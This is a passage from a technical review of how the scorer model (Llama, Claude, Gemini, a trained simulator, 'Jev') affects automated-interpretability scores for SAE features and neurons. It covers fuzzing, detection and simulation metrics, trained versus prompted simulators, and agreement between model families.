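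| Change | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer: Llama 8B to Llama 70B | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Scorer: Llama 70B to Claude | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Explainer: Llama 8B to Llama 70B | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Explainer: Llama 70B to Claude | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Explainer: Llama 70B to human | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Examples shown to the explainer: 10 to 40 | +0.03 | +0.03 | |
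| SAE on Gemma 2 9B: 16,000 to 131,000 features | +0.03 | +0.04 | |
| Gemma 2 9B: neurons to the larger SAE | +0.14 | +0.15 | |

The row for neurons uses only the 32 most active neurons at each token, which makes them sparser and easier to explain.

With simulation scoring, explanations written by people scored 0.07 higher than Llama 70B's, and switching the scorer from Llama 8B to Claude also raised scores by 0.07. The human advantage could therefore disappear if one group scored human explanations with Llama 8B and another scored Llama 70B's explanations with Claude.

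Using different scorers can also reverse a comparison between SAEs of different widths. With Llama 70B as the scorer, the larger SAE has a median fuzzing score of 0.76 and the smaller one 0.73. If Llama 8B had scored the larger SAE, its median would have been about 0.70, and a reader comparing that with a published 0.73 for the smaller SAE would have wrongly ranked the smaller one higher. The gap between SAE features and neurons is large enough that such a mismatch would not reverse their ranking.

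van der Ben and colleagues provide another yardstick. They compared three SAE designs using Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest difference on Pythia-160M was 0.44, in simulation, and the same two designs differed by only 0.01 in fuzzing. If fuzzing scores are roughly normally distributed, the quartiles in the earlier version of Paulo and colleagues' paper imply a standard deviation of about 0.13, so replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B comes to a $d$ of about 0.5. That is more than any difference between SAE designs that van der Ben and colleagues found on that model.

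The choice of test texts can affect scores even more than the choice of scorer. Across four collections of text, van der Ben and colleagues' average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, a spread about twice the difference between scores from Llama 8B and Claude. Their average detection score varied much less, from 0.655 to 0.688. They used the same scorer throughout, so any effect of the scorer would be additional.

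The choice of scorer matters little in a comparison if every method is scored with the same one and a weaker scorer lowers all the scores together. An example from image models suggests that this may happen. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) scored five methods for describing neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and then repeated the test with a weaker simulator. Every method's score fell. The best method's score fell the most, possibly because its explainer was related to the original simulator, but it still came first with 0.296, ahead of the runner-up's 0.255. If its original lead had been smaller, it might have lost first place.

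### How small can a scorer be?

Models below a certain size fail at the rating task. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest model that could do the rating in their evaluation toolkit, the source of the purity metric. The model reads 15 texts at a time, rates each from 0 to 2 for how clearly it shows the concept in the explanation, and must return the ratings as a Python dictionary. If the format is wrong, the program tries once more.

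One study used GPT-4o's ratings as the reference and measured how often five other models agreed with them. The explanations came from Neuronpedia and described SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on 0 (absent) | 63.8% | 77.4% | 82.0% | 88.7% | 93.4% |
| Agreement on 1 (partly present) | 22.1% | 9.9% | 14.6% | 31.5% | 44.8% |
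| Agreement on 2 (clearly present) | 20.9% | 70.3% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 79.3% |
| Valid answers | 8.8% | 72.2% | 82.8% | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The percentage of valid answers probably counts the answers that the program could use. The paper's caption describes it as the share of samples "correctly classified", but that can't be right, because Llama 70B's agreement over all three classes works out at about 84%, which is lower than its 88.3% of valid answers. If the percentage does count usable answers, more than nine in ten of Llama 1B's answers were unusable, and its agreement figures cover only the small remainder.

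Among Llama models of 3B and larger, agreement rises with size in every class. Puri and colleagues concluded that models smaller than Llama 3.1 8B are probably inadequate, although the 3B model may be good enough for texts that clearly match or clearly don't.

From the 3B model upwards, every model's ratings agree with GPT-4o's least often on partial matches, and even GPT-4o mini's agree less than half the time. FADE's purity metric excludes texts rated 1, the rating for a partial match, but the excluded texts differ from model to model, so the disagreement can still affect the score.

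Overall agreement would be a poor measure here because GPT-4o rated about 85% of the texts 0. A program that rated every text 0 would match GPT-4o slightly more often than Llama 70B does. Llama 70B gave a higher rating to 11.3% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0. If that share holds for all 243,233 such texts, Llama 70B would rate about 27,000 of them above 0, which is more than the 19,716 texts that GPT-4o rated as clear matches.

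Of the two best models, Llama 70B accepted more of GPT-4o's clear matches, and GPT-4o mini rejected more of the texts without the concept. Llama therefore looks more lenient than GPT-4o mini, and a single ranking by quality would not show this difference.

The comparison uses GPT-4o's ratings as the reference instead of human ratings, so high agreement means that a model rates texts as GPT-4o does. GPT-4o mini may have an advantage because it comes from the same developer. The comparison also doesn't measure how much a feature's final score changes when a different model does the rating.

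### Newer scorers

Paulo and colleagues and Puri and colleagues (FADE) compared only scorers from 2024 or earlier, and later work still relies on their comparisons. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues cited both papers to explain why they did not vary the scorer. Newer comparisons exist, but they change other things besides the scorer's size.

Chen recomputed fuzzing scores from runs that Neuronpedia had stored in early 2025 for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.812. This 0.05 gap is nearly as large as the one between Llama 8B and Llama 70B in Paulo and colleagues' data, so fuzzing scores can rise beyond Llama 70B's level. On another set of 50 features, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 0.858, compared with 0.841 for the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.790 for Llama 70B. With so few features, the small difference between the two Gemini models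 may be due to chance.

Some of Gemini's lead over Llama may be unrelated to understanding explanations, because the number of marked tokens in these tests partly reveals the answer. A rule that only counts the marks reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models tended to score higher on features where this rule also did well, which could mean that they used the marks too, or that some features are easier for any method.

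For simulation, Chen compared Llama 3.1 8B with Jev on texts cut at random positions. Llama averaged 0.194 and Jev 0.331, a difference about twice that between Llama 8B and Claude in Paulo and colleagues' table. Both models scored below 0.02 with shuffled explanations, so guessing doesn't explain the difference. But part of Jev's lead probably comes from the format, because each of its questions contained the token to be rated, whereas Llama rated every token in a text in one pass.

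Researchers still use small scorers, sometimes alongside large ones. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) computed detection scores for two SAEs, one trained on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Llama 3.3 70B, and used each model as the scorer for its own SAE. Scores for different explanations of the same SAE's features are comparable because the scorer stays the same. Scores for the two SAEs are harder to compare because the scorers also differ, and in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, using a 70B scorer instead of an 8B one raised detection scores by about 0.05.

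## Do scorers trained for the task agree with prompted ones?

The scorers compared so far were mostly general-purpose models that followed instructions in a prompt. Researchers can also train a model as a scorer by showing it many explanations along with the activations it should predict. In the most direct comparison, a trained simulator's and a prompted simulator's average scores for the same explanations differed by about 0.2, but both simulators scored automated explanations above human ones.

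### How Transluce trained a simulator

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), of the research lab Transluce, set out to explain all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The neurons can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, so each needed two explanations. The explainer generated 25 candidates for each explanation, and the researchers kept the one with the highest simulation score. They therefore had to score about 23 million candidates.

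Prompted simulation was too slow for this because only a large model could do the task from a prompt alone, and the prompt had to include a separator and a blank for every token. Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, continuing its training on the new task. The fine-tuned simulator receives only the explanation and the text. At each position, it predicts the neuron's activation on the current token as a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next token as a language model normally would. Simulation for the whole database cost $5,174. Paulo and colleagues estimated that prompted simulation would cost $3,600 for just 100,000 explanations, although with four times as many texts for each.

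The simulator also splits text into the same tokens as the network it simulates, which removes the mismatch that troubles other simulators.

Training a simulator requires accurate explanations, since a simulator can't learn to apply an explanation that is wrong. Accurate explanations are expensive to write by hand, so Choi and colleagues trained in two stages:

1. They took about 2,100 neurons and collected 25 texts for each direction of each neuron, 20 with the strongest activations and 5 random. They paired every text with a randomly chosen candidate explanation, good or bad, and trained a first simulator on these roughly 105,000 pairs.
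2. The first simulator scored the candidates for a new sample of 2,000 neurons. Choi and colleagues kept the best candidate for each, paired it with five texts, and trained a second simulator on the result. This second simulator scored the database.

The candidates varied widely in quality. For example, one neuron is active on word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "CAB". Of five candidate explanations, the one that listed such fragments scored 0.86. The other four, which mentioned things like technical terms or the quality of a product, scored between 0.01 and 0.28.

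When an explanation is unrelated to the neuron, the simulator can best reduce its training error by ignoring the explanation and guessing from the text. The first stage uses random candidates, so it partly trains the simulator to guess this way. The second stage should correct some of this, but it uses the first simulator to identify good explanations, so any bias in how the first simulator rates explanations can carry over to the second.

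### Human and automated explanations

To test their explanations, Choi and colleagues compared them with human ones on 100 random neurons. Four people first explained a few neurons each, and the one whose explanations consistently scored highest, who was also one of the authors, explained the 100. This annotator could run the trained simulator on a draft and revise it, and wrote about three explanations per neuron. The automated explainer, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, wrote 25. On each side, the explanation with the highest score on one set of texts went on to a second set, which produced these averages:

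| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons on which automated scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The automated explanations scored higher with both simulators, but the difference was more significant with the trained simulator ($p = 4 \times 10^{-9}$) than with the prompted one ($p = 0.02$).

Scores from the prompted simulator were lower by 0.23 for automated explanations and 0.21 for human ones, so the gap between the two kinds of explanation changed far less than the scores themselves. Both averages were about 62% of those from the trained simulator, as they would be if the prompted simulator shrank every score by the same factor. Paulo and colleagues gained only 0.03 by moving from a prompted 8B simulator to a prompted 70B one. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, the 8B model gave much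 higher scores than the 70B model because it had been trained for the task, although some of the difference may come from the prompt. They used the 2023 format from Bills and colleagues for the 70B model and did not look for a better one.

Two simulators can agree on average and still disagree on individual neurons. The automated explanation won on 75 neurons with one simulator and 65 with the other, so the winner changed on at least 10 neurons and possibly as many as 60. The published counts don't show where in that range the actual number falls. If the two simulators' results on individual neurons were unrelated, the winner would change on about 42.

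The prompted check was necessary because the trained simulator was trained on explanations from a similar explainer. The check isn't fully independent, though, because the annotator had revised explanations to suit the trained simulator, and the test compared the best of about 3 human explanations with the best of 25 automated ones. If the trained simulator gives higher scores for some quirk of wording, 25 attempts are more likely to include it than 3. The prompted simulator presumably doesn't share that preference, but it also favoured the automated explanations, which suggests that such quirks don't fully explain their lead.

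The two simulators also agreed when Choi and colleagues compared two ways of showing activations to the explainer. One listed a number after every token, as Bills and colleagues had done, and the other marked only the strongly active tokens. Marking tokens led to higher scores with both simulators. The trained simulator might have been biased here too, since all its training explanations came from that format, but the prompted one was not trained on those explanations.

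### What a simulator can learn besides English

Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can teach a simulator "uninterpretable patterns between the description and neuron activations". Suppose that, in the training data, explanations beginning with "technical terms" often belonged to neurons that are active on punctuation. A trained simulator could learn to predict activity on commas whenever an explanation begins that way. The explanation would score well, but it would mislead a person into expecting the neuron to be active on technical terms. A prompted simulator isn't trained on these pairs, so it can't learn this link from them.

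As a remedy, Choi and colleagues suggest training the simulator on the activations people predict from an explanation, instead of on the real ones. Such a simulator would probably give lower scores, since it would learn to reproduce human mistakes. With both simulators they tested, human and automated explanations tended to score high or low on the same neurons. They call this a good sign but not proof that the simulator interprets explanations as people do.

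The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's own skill at matching patterns, whether the simulator is prompted or trained. A trained simulator also learns patterns specific to one explainer, one network and one way of choosing texts.

### Later trained simulators

Transluce has made its simulator public, and others have reused it or trained their own with the same method. Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, trained a simulator for models that process proteins.

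Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, followed the recipe for SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, with explanations from Neuronpedia as training data. They then compared several explainers using both the trained simulator and a prompted judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which rated from 0 to 1 how closely each new explanation matched Neuronpedia's. Some of their results were:

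| Source of the explanations | Prompted judge | Trained simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned (LoRA) | 0.760 | 0.456 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned | 0.771 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned (LoRA) | 0.741 | 0.452 |
| Explanation of the most similar known feature | 0.585 | 0.337 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five tries | 0.401 | 0.364 |
| Neuronpedia | 1.000 | 0.433 |

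LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes few of a model's weights. The 70B row is for the version whose inputs Li and colleagues first aligned with the smaller model.

The two scorers rank some of these sources differently. The judge rated the Instruct model among the best explainers, while the simulator scored it significantly below the best. The simulator also scored the untrained Llama above the method that borrows the explanation of the most similar feature, while the judge scored it far below. Having five tries probably helped the untrained model, but it had five with both scorers.

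This is a weaker test of agreement than Choi and colleagues' because the simulator tested explanations against activations, while the judge compared them only with Neuronpedia's explanations, which are sometimes wrong. For example, one feature is active on phrases like "rather than". Neuronpedia's explanation is technical terms about computation, while the fine-tuned explainer's is comparisons and contrasts, which is correct. A judge that treats Neuronpedia's explanation as correct has to reject the better one. When Li and colleagues checked 100 explanations that the judge had rated 0, they attributed about 43% of the low ratings to bad or vague reference explanations and 11% to the judge.

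Such errors also help explain why two of the fine-tuned explainers in the table score higher than Neuronpedia on the simulator (0.456 and 0.452 against 0.433). Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in Neuronpedia's explanations. The explainers may also have learned the most typical wording in the training data, which the simulator handles best. Running a prompted simulator on the same explanations could help distinguish between these two causes.

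Transluce's original simulator was still in use in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, explained eight groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct uses to answer questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They wrote two kinds of explanation for each group, and used a different scorer for each kind:

- For which input tokens drive the group, the scorer was Transluce's simulator. Human explanations averaged 0.779 and automated ones 0.774, and each side won on four groups.
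- For how the group affects the model's next word, the scorer was a prompted Claude Haiku 4.5. Human explanations averaged 0.648 and automated ones 0.812, and the automated ones won on seven groups and tied on one.

The tasks and explainers differed as well as the scorers, so the choice of scorer may not explain why the trained one found a tie and the prompted one found a clear winner. Claude Haiku also wrote the automated explanations that it scored. Transluce's simulator had learned to predict single neurons' activations, but here it had to predict the influence of input tokens on a group of neurons. With only eight groups, the result is weak evidence about the scorers.

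### GPT-4, Jev and Llama on the same neurons

Chen compared scorers more cleanly, using the same explanations and texts for each. The comparison covered 400 GPT-2 XL neurons for which OpenAI had published GPT-4's explanations and simulated activations. Chen added two simulators, Jev and Llama 3.1 8B with the original kind of prompt. Jev belongs somewhere between the trained and prompted scorers, because its maker built it to choose among listed answers but hasn't disclosed its training data.

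| Simulator | Average score | Neurons on which it beat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.160 | |
| Jev | 0.197 | 256 of 400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.125 | 182 of 400 |

Jev outperformed GPT-4 by a statistically clear margin ($p = 2.3 \times 10^{-8}$). Llama, a small open model from 2024, came fairly close to the much larger GPT-4 from 2023, scoring lower but without a statistically clear difference ($p = 0.08$).

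Chen considered two mundane explanations for Jev's lead. First, Jev sees the whole text, whereas GPT-4's simulator sees only the part before each token. Restricting Jev to that part on 100 neurons lowered its score only slightly, from 0.185 to 0.182. Second, OpenAI's data has been public since 2023 and may have been in Jev's training data, which Chen could not rule out.

An answer format like Jev's is not enough by itself to make a model a good scorer. Chen also tested two small open models of the same type, with 322 million and 421 million parameters, on identical inputs. They averaged 0.012 and 0.000, no better than with shuffled explanations.

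### Where Jev's lead comes from

A higher simulation score doesn't necessarily mean better predictions about tokens. For example, a feature might be active at strength 10 on "stop" in "They won't stop until Friday" and never active in "The meeting begins on Tuesday". A simulator that predicts 5 on every word of the first text and 0 on every word of the second scores 0.33 because it picked the right text, even though it hasn't located the active word. Another simulator predicts 5 on "stop" and "begins" and 0 elsewhere. It doesn't distinguish between the texts, but it scores 0.67 because it found the right word in the first one.

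Chen's formula from the previous section separates these two skills. The within-text term rises with $r_w$, which measures how well the simulator finds the right tokens in a text. The between-text term is $r_b\,\eta\,\hat{\eta}$, where $r_b$ measures how well the simulator tells texts apart, and $\eta$ and $\hat{\eta}$ measure how much the real and predicted activations vary from text to text. The formula follows from writing each activation as its text's average plus a deviation. The deviations in a text add up to zero, so the products of deviations and averages cancel in the covariance, leaving one sum within texts and one between them. In the example, the simulator that picked the right text gets its entire score from the between-text term, and the one that found the right word gets its entire score from the within-text term.

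Applied to the 400 neurons, the split looks like this:

| | GPT-4 | Jev | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation score $r$ | 0.160 | 0.197 | +0.037 |
| Within-text term | | | +0.010 |
| Between-text term | | | +0.027 |
| Within-text correlation $r_w$ | 0.143 | 0.165 | +0.022 |
| Between-text correlation $r_b$ | 0.270 | 0.322 | +0.052 |
| Spread between texts $\hat{\eta}$ | 0.296 | 0.393 | +0.097 |
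| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.083 | 0.074 | −0.009 |

Almost three quarters of Jev's lead comes from distinguishing active texts from inactive ones. Jev is also somewhat better at finding the right token, as its higher within-text correlation $r_w$ shows. But its predictions vary more from text to text, which makes $\hat{\eta}$ larger and gives $r_w$ less weight in the score.

Simulators can gain a lot from the between-text term on this test set because half of the set consists of the texts that activate the neuron most. OpenAI's files list the five strongest texts first, and Chen found that a rule predicting activity on those five and nowhere else scores 0.227, more than either simulator. GPT-4 did not see the texts in this order, so it could not have used the rule. Still, the result shows how high a simulator can score on this test without identifying any of the tokens that activate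 the neuron.

Which simulator is better on these neurons depends on the correlation measure. Jev's lead in Pearson correlation disappears in rank correlation, where GPT-4 is slightly but not significantly ahead ($p = 0.051$). When Jev chose from four levels instead of ten, GPT-4's lead in rank correlation became significant ($p = 0.014$). The two measures probably disagree because a few very strong activations dominate the Pearson correlation, whereas rank correlation gives every token equal weight, including the many on which the neuron is barely active.

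### A scorer that learned the test format

On ordinary text cut at random positions, by contrast, Jev's score came mostly from finding the right tokens, and it needed the explanation to do so. Chen used 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small, with about ten passages of 64 tokens for each, half of them chosen because the feature was active. Chen computed these activations for the first time, so they could not have been in any model's training data. The scores of 0.331 for Jev and 0.194 for Llama come from these passages, and both fell almost to zero with shuffled explanations. Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 came from within texts.

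The small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's cropped snippets did not perform as well. Chen fine-tuned an existing sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters on the snippets of 360 features to predict which tokens were active, given an explanation and a text. The table compares the resulting model with the other scorers on cropped snippets and on the randomly cut passages.

| Scorer | Cropped snippets | Random passages | Fall |
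|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, trained on snippets | 0.526 | 0.193 | 63% |
| Encoder, trained without explanations | 0.438 | | |
| Jev | 0.478 | 0.331 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.386 | 0.194 | 50% |

The encoder's snippets came from 100 features that it had not trained on, so the first column doesn't compare exactly the same features. The encoder still has the highest score on snippets, so someone who tested these scorers only on snippets would have chosen it. But on random passages it does no better than a prompted Llama and much worse than Jev.

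The fall alone is not strong evidence that the encoder learned the format. The random passages are longer and include more inactive text, which makes them harder for any scorer, and Llama lost half its score without having trained on snippets. The encoder trained without explanations provides stronger evidence. It scored 0.438 on the snippets of features that were new to it, and training with explanations added only 0.088. The encoder could get most of its score from the snippets alone, by learning which words tend to activate features and where in the snippet they appear. A rule that predicts activity only on the middle token scores higher than either encoder, at 0.732.

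Only training a second copy of the encoder without explanations showed how well a scorer could do on the snippets alone. When Chen gave the copy trained with explanations a blank one instead, it kept only 12% of its score. It may have failed because it had never seen a blank explanation in training, so the drop doesn't show that nearly all of its score depended on the explanation. It kept 31% with another feature's explanation, which at least looks normal. Even that understates how much the encoder can learn from the snippets, because a wrong explanation can steer it towards the wrong tokens.

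Transluce's simulator could have learned its test format in a similar way. In both its training and test sets, 20 of every 25 texts were chosen for strong activations, so predicting a strong activation somewhere in each text would usually be right. However, the texts were not cropped around the strongest token, so that token's position was not available as an easy clue. The simulator also seems to use the explanations, since the five explanations of the "ab" neuron scored from 0.01 to 0.86. Choi and colleagues did not report scores with shuffled explanations, so it is unclear how much of the 0.2 gain over the prompted simulator comes from using explanations better and how much from having learned the test format.

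## Do different model families rank features and explanations alike?

Large models from different families rank features in broadly the same order. In the two direct comparisons, their scores for the same features had correlations between 0.65 and 0.91. It is much less clear whether they would prefer the same explanation of a feature, or the same explainer or SAE, because hardly anyone has rescored the same explanations with models from several families.

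Two scorers can agree on how they rank features but disagree on how they rank explainers or SAEs, or the reverse. A scorer that misreads one odd explanation lowers that feature's rank but barely changes an average over hundreds of features. A scorer that gives broad explanations higher scores than another scorer does might rank most features about the same and still reverse the order of two explainers or SAEs, as in the invented example of the narrow and broad explanations.

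### Noise limits how well two scorers can agree

The same scorer can give an explanation different scores on different runs. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run on the same texts can produce different answers. A new sample of test texts can also change the score, even if the scorer is perfectly consistent. A difference between two scorers' rankings is therefore evidence about the scorers only if it is larger than the difference between two rankings from the same scorer.

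A scorer's reliability is the correlation between two repeats of its own test. If every score is a stable value plus independent noise, two scorers with reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$ have an observed correlation of

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $r_{\text{stable}}$ is the correlation between their stable values. Noise spreads out each scorer's scores without making them rise and fall together, so it lowers the correlation. Even if the stable values agree perfectly, the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed $\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, this ceiling is $\sqrt{0.48}$, or about 0.69. An observed correlation of 0.65 would then mean that the two scorers agree almost perfectly.

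Current judges' scores can vary between runs on the same outputs. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, ran the same GPT-5.4 judge three times on the same outputs. Reliability across the runs ranged from 0.78 to 0.89, depending on which system had produced the slides.

Noise limits how closely two scorers' results can correlate, and the sources of that noise depend on whether the scorers read the same texts. If they do, an unlucky sample affects both, so the only limit is the noise from rerunning each scorer. If each scorer reads its own sample, differences between the samples lower the limit further. Rerun noise is tiny for Jev, the model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. When Chen reran it on identical inputs, fewer than 10% of the token ratings were exactly the same, but the old and new ratings correlated at 0.995 or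 more.

Chen's data include an example of this second case. Jev's scores for 49 features on cropped snippets had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on randomly cut passages. Chen's split-half estimates of the limits were 0.925 for the snippets and 0.888 for the passages. If these figures are reliabilities, noise alone would limit the correlation to about 0.91, so changing the texts probably reordered the features somewhat. A researcher who gave the snippets to one scorer and the passages to another could easily have attributed this reordering to the scorers.

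### Features: finding the odd one out

The widest comparison of families uses a test that doesn't involve explanations. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave each evaluator five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four of them activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Markers show the active tokens in the four excerpts and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The evaluator tries to identify the intruder, and the feature's score is how often the evaluator is right, which would be 20% by guessing.

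Five models scored 56 SAE features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model, and the authors scored them too for comparison. The table shows the Pearson correlations between the evaluators' scores. QwQ is a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| | Human | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | QwQ 32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | | | | |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.91 | | | |
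| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The four larger models come from four different developers, and their scores correlate at 0.85 to 0.91. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, any two of these models rank a random pair of features in the same order 82% to 86% of the time. Each model answered about 100 questions per feature, so noise alone would probably lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.97, and some of the disagreement therefore reflects real differences in how the models score.

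Llama 8B correlates with the larger models at only 0.58 to 0.65. Its lowest correlation is with Llama 70B, the only other model from its family, so a shared family did not make these two rank features alike. But Llama 8B was right only 27% of the time, 7 points above guessing, which leaves little room for its scores to differ between features. With 100 questions per score, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.044. If the real differences between features were about that large, Llama 8B's reliability would be 0.5, and its correlation with any other model could reach only about 0.7. Its low correlations may then come mostly from noise rather than from real disagreement about which features are clear.

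The human column is also noisy, because the human answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature. This noise probably limits a model's correlation with the human to around 0.9, and Gemini and Claude are close to that, at 0.83 and 0.84. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude correlated at 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other. This 0.17 gap is larger than any difference among the four larger models in the human column, but each person answered only three to five questions per feature on this set.

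The evaluators never read an explanation, so how strictly they would read one can't affect these scores. The correlations show that large models recognise much the same patterns in text, but a scorer also has to interpret explanations. When Paulo and Belrose scored the same 56 features using explanations, the scores correlated with the model's intruder scores at 0.74 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. Switching to a test with explanations therefore changed the order of features more than switching between large models did, though bad explanations may account for part of the change.

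### Features: two judges, the same explanations

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from two model families rated the same explanations. Its agent explains an SAE feature by what activates it and what it makes the model more likely to write. For example, a feature might activate on "cat" and "kitten" and promote "cute" and "lovely". DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote, revised and judged the explanations for 250 features of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5.6-Sol then judged them using the same evidence and rules, but without seeing DeepSeek's ratings.

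The judges computed two scores. For the Output score, Liu and colleagues amplify the feature inside the running network and measure the change $\Delta(v)$ in the logit of each token $v$, which is the network's raw score for that token as the next one. They keep up to 30 of the most promoted tokens, $T^+$, and up to 30 of the most suppressed, $T^-$. The judge reads the explanation of what the feature promotes and sets $a_v$ to 1 for each token that fits it and to 0 for the others. The score is

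$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v\,\Delta(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}$$

Only $a_v$ depends on the judge. Suppose the feature raises "cute" by 4, "lovely" by 3 and "purr" by 3, and the explanation is "affectionate words". A judge that accepts "cute" and "lovely" gives a score of 0.7, and one that also accepts "purr" gives 1.0. An explanation loses points if it also fits suppressed tokens, which discourages very broad explanations. An explanation passes if it scores at least 0.5.

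For the Functional score, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the proposed link between what activates the feature and what it promotes. A rating of 4 or 5 is a pass. The two judges agreed as follows:

| | Same pass decision | Average absolute difference | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output score | 87.1% | 0.129 | 0.811 | 0.783 |
| Functional score | 80.4% | 0.531 | 0.649 | 0.710 |

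DeepSeek passed most of the explanations, which makes high agreement on pass decisions easy to reach. At least 215 of the 250 features passed on the Output score, and at least 200 on the Functional score. If the explanations GPT judged again had about the same pass rates, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with DeepSeek on at least 86% of the Output decisions and 80% of the Functional ones. The correlations are better evidence of agreement, because a judge that gave every explanation the same score would have no correlation with DeepSeek.

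Even the correlation for the Functional score is hard to interpret, because DeepSeek gave many features the same rating. In its ratings, 200 features passed every test with a Functional threshold of 4, but only 41 would have passed with a threshold of 5, so at least 159 were rated exactly 4. Since these features are tied, the two judges' rankings could agree only on how the other features compared with this group and with each other.

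Liu and colleagues' agent also narrowed the range of scores by revising each explanation for up to ten rounds, using DeepSeek's ratings as feedback. This left few bad explanations for the judges to tell apart from good ones. In a separate sample of 40 features, chosen to include low, middle and high Functional scores, DeepSeek's ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those of two human researchers. The wider range of quality in that sample could explain why these correlations are higher than the one between DeepSeek and GPT, so they don't show that DeepSeek agrees better with people.

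Liu and colleagues did not publish repeated ratings from either judge, so the ceiling on the judges' agreement is unknown. The higher rank correlation for the Output score makes sense because both judges used the same measured logit changes and only had to decide which tokens fitted, whereas the Functional score was an overall impression.

### Features: the stored fuzzing scores

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs would allow a larger test. In those runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.05 higher than Llama 3.1 70B on 500 features. Both models appear to have scored the same explanations. When a feature's runs covered more than one explanation, Chen kept only the explanation with the most runs, which left 500 runs by each model and one by Claude. The gap therefore probably comes from the scorers rather than the explanations.

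On the smaller set of 50 features, the two Gemini models' average scores are closer to each other than to Llama 70B's, which would fit with each family having its own typical level. But three models are too few to tell whether the difference comes from family or ability.

Scorers with similar averages could still rank features differently, and Chen did not publish the correlation between their scores for individual features. On the 50 features, both Gemini models tended to score higher when a feature's activation was concentrated on the middle token of the snippet, with Spearman correlations of 0.42 and 0.50. Chen did not find a reliable correlation for Llama. The Gemini models' rankings may therefore depend partly on something that affects Llama's less, although 50 features are too few to establish this.

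Any calculation of the missing correlation will also have to allow for small test sets. Each feature has 20 activating examples and only five non-activating ones. One wrong answer on a non-activating example lowers the feature's balanced accuracy by 0.1, twice the average gap between Gemini and Llama, so a single answer can move a feature far up or down the ranking.

### Choosing between explanations of one feature

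Rival explanations of the same feature are often close in quality, so noise can decide which one scores higher. Suppose one explanation would score 0.80 in detection on an unlimited supply of texts and another would score 0.76. On a test with 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.06 if their errors are independent. The worse explanation then scores higher about a quarter of the time. Two scorers with the same long-run scores for both explanations, each tested on its own sample of texts, would pick different winners for about 37% of such pairs.

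Chen found this problem in real data. Jev scored all 105 Neuronpedia explanations of 49 features, once on cropped snippets and once on the randomly cut passages. Of these features, 43 had two explanations, five had three and one had four. The same explanation scored highest both times for 36 features, compared with about 23 expected by chance. The top explanation changed for the other 13 features (27%).

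The new texts do not appear to have caused those changes, because Jev's top-scoring explanation varied about as much within each set of texts as between the two sets. When Chen split each set in half, the top explanation differed between the halves for 25% of the features in one set and 31% in the other. It differed for 29% when a half from one set was compared with a half from the other. With about ten passages per feature, Jev's scores could not reliably identify the best explanation.

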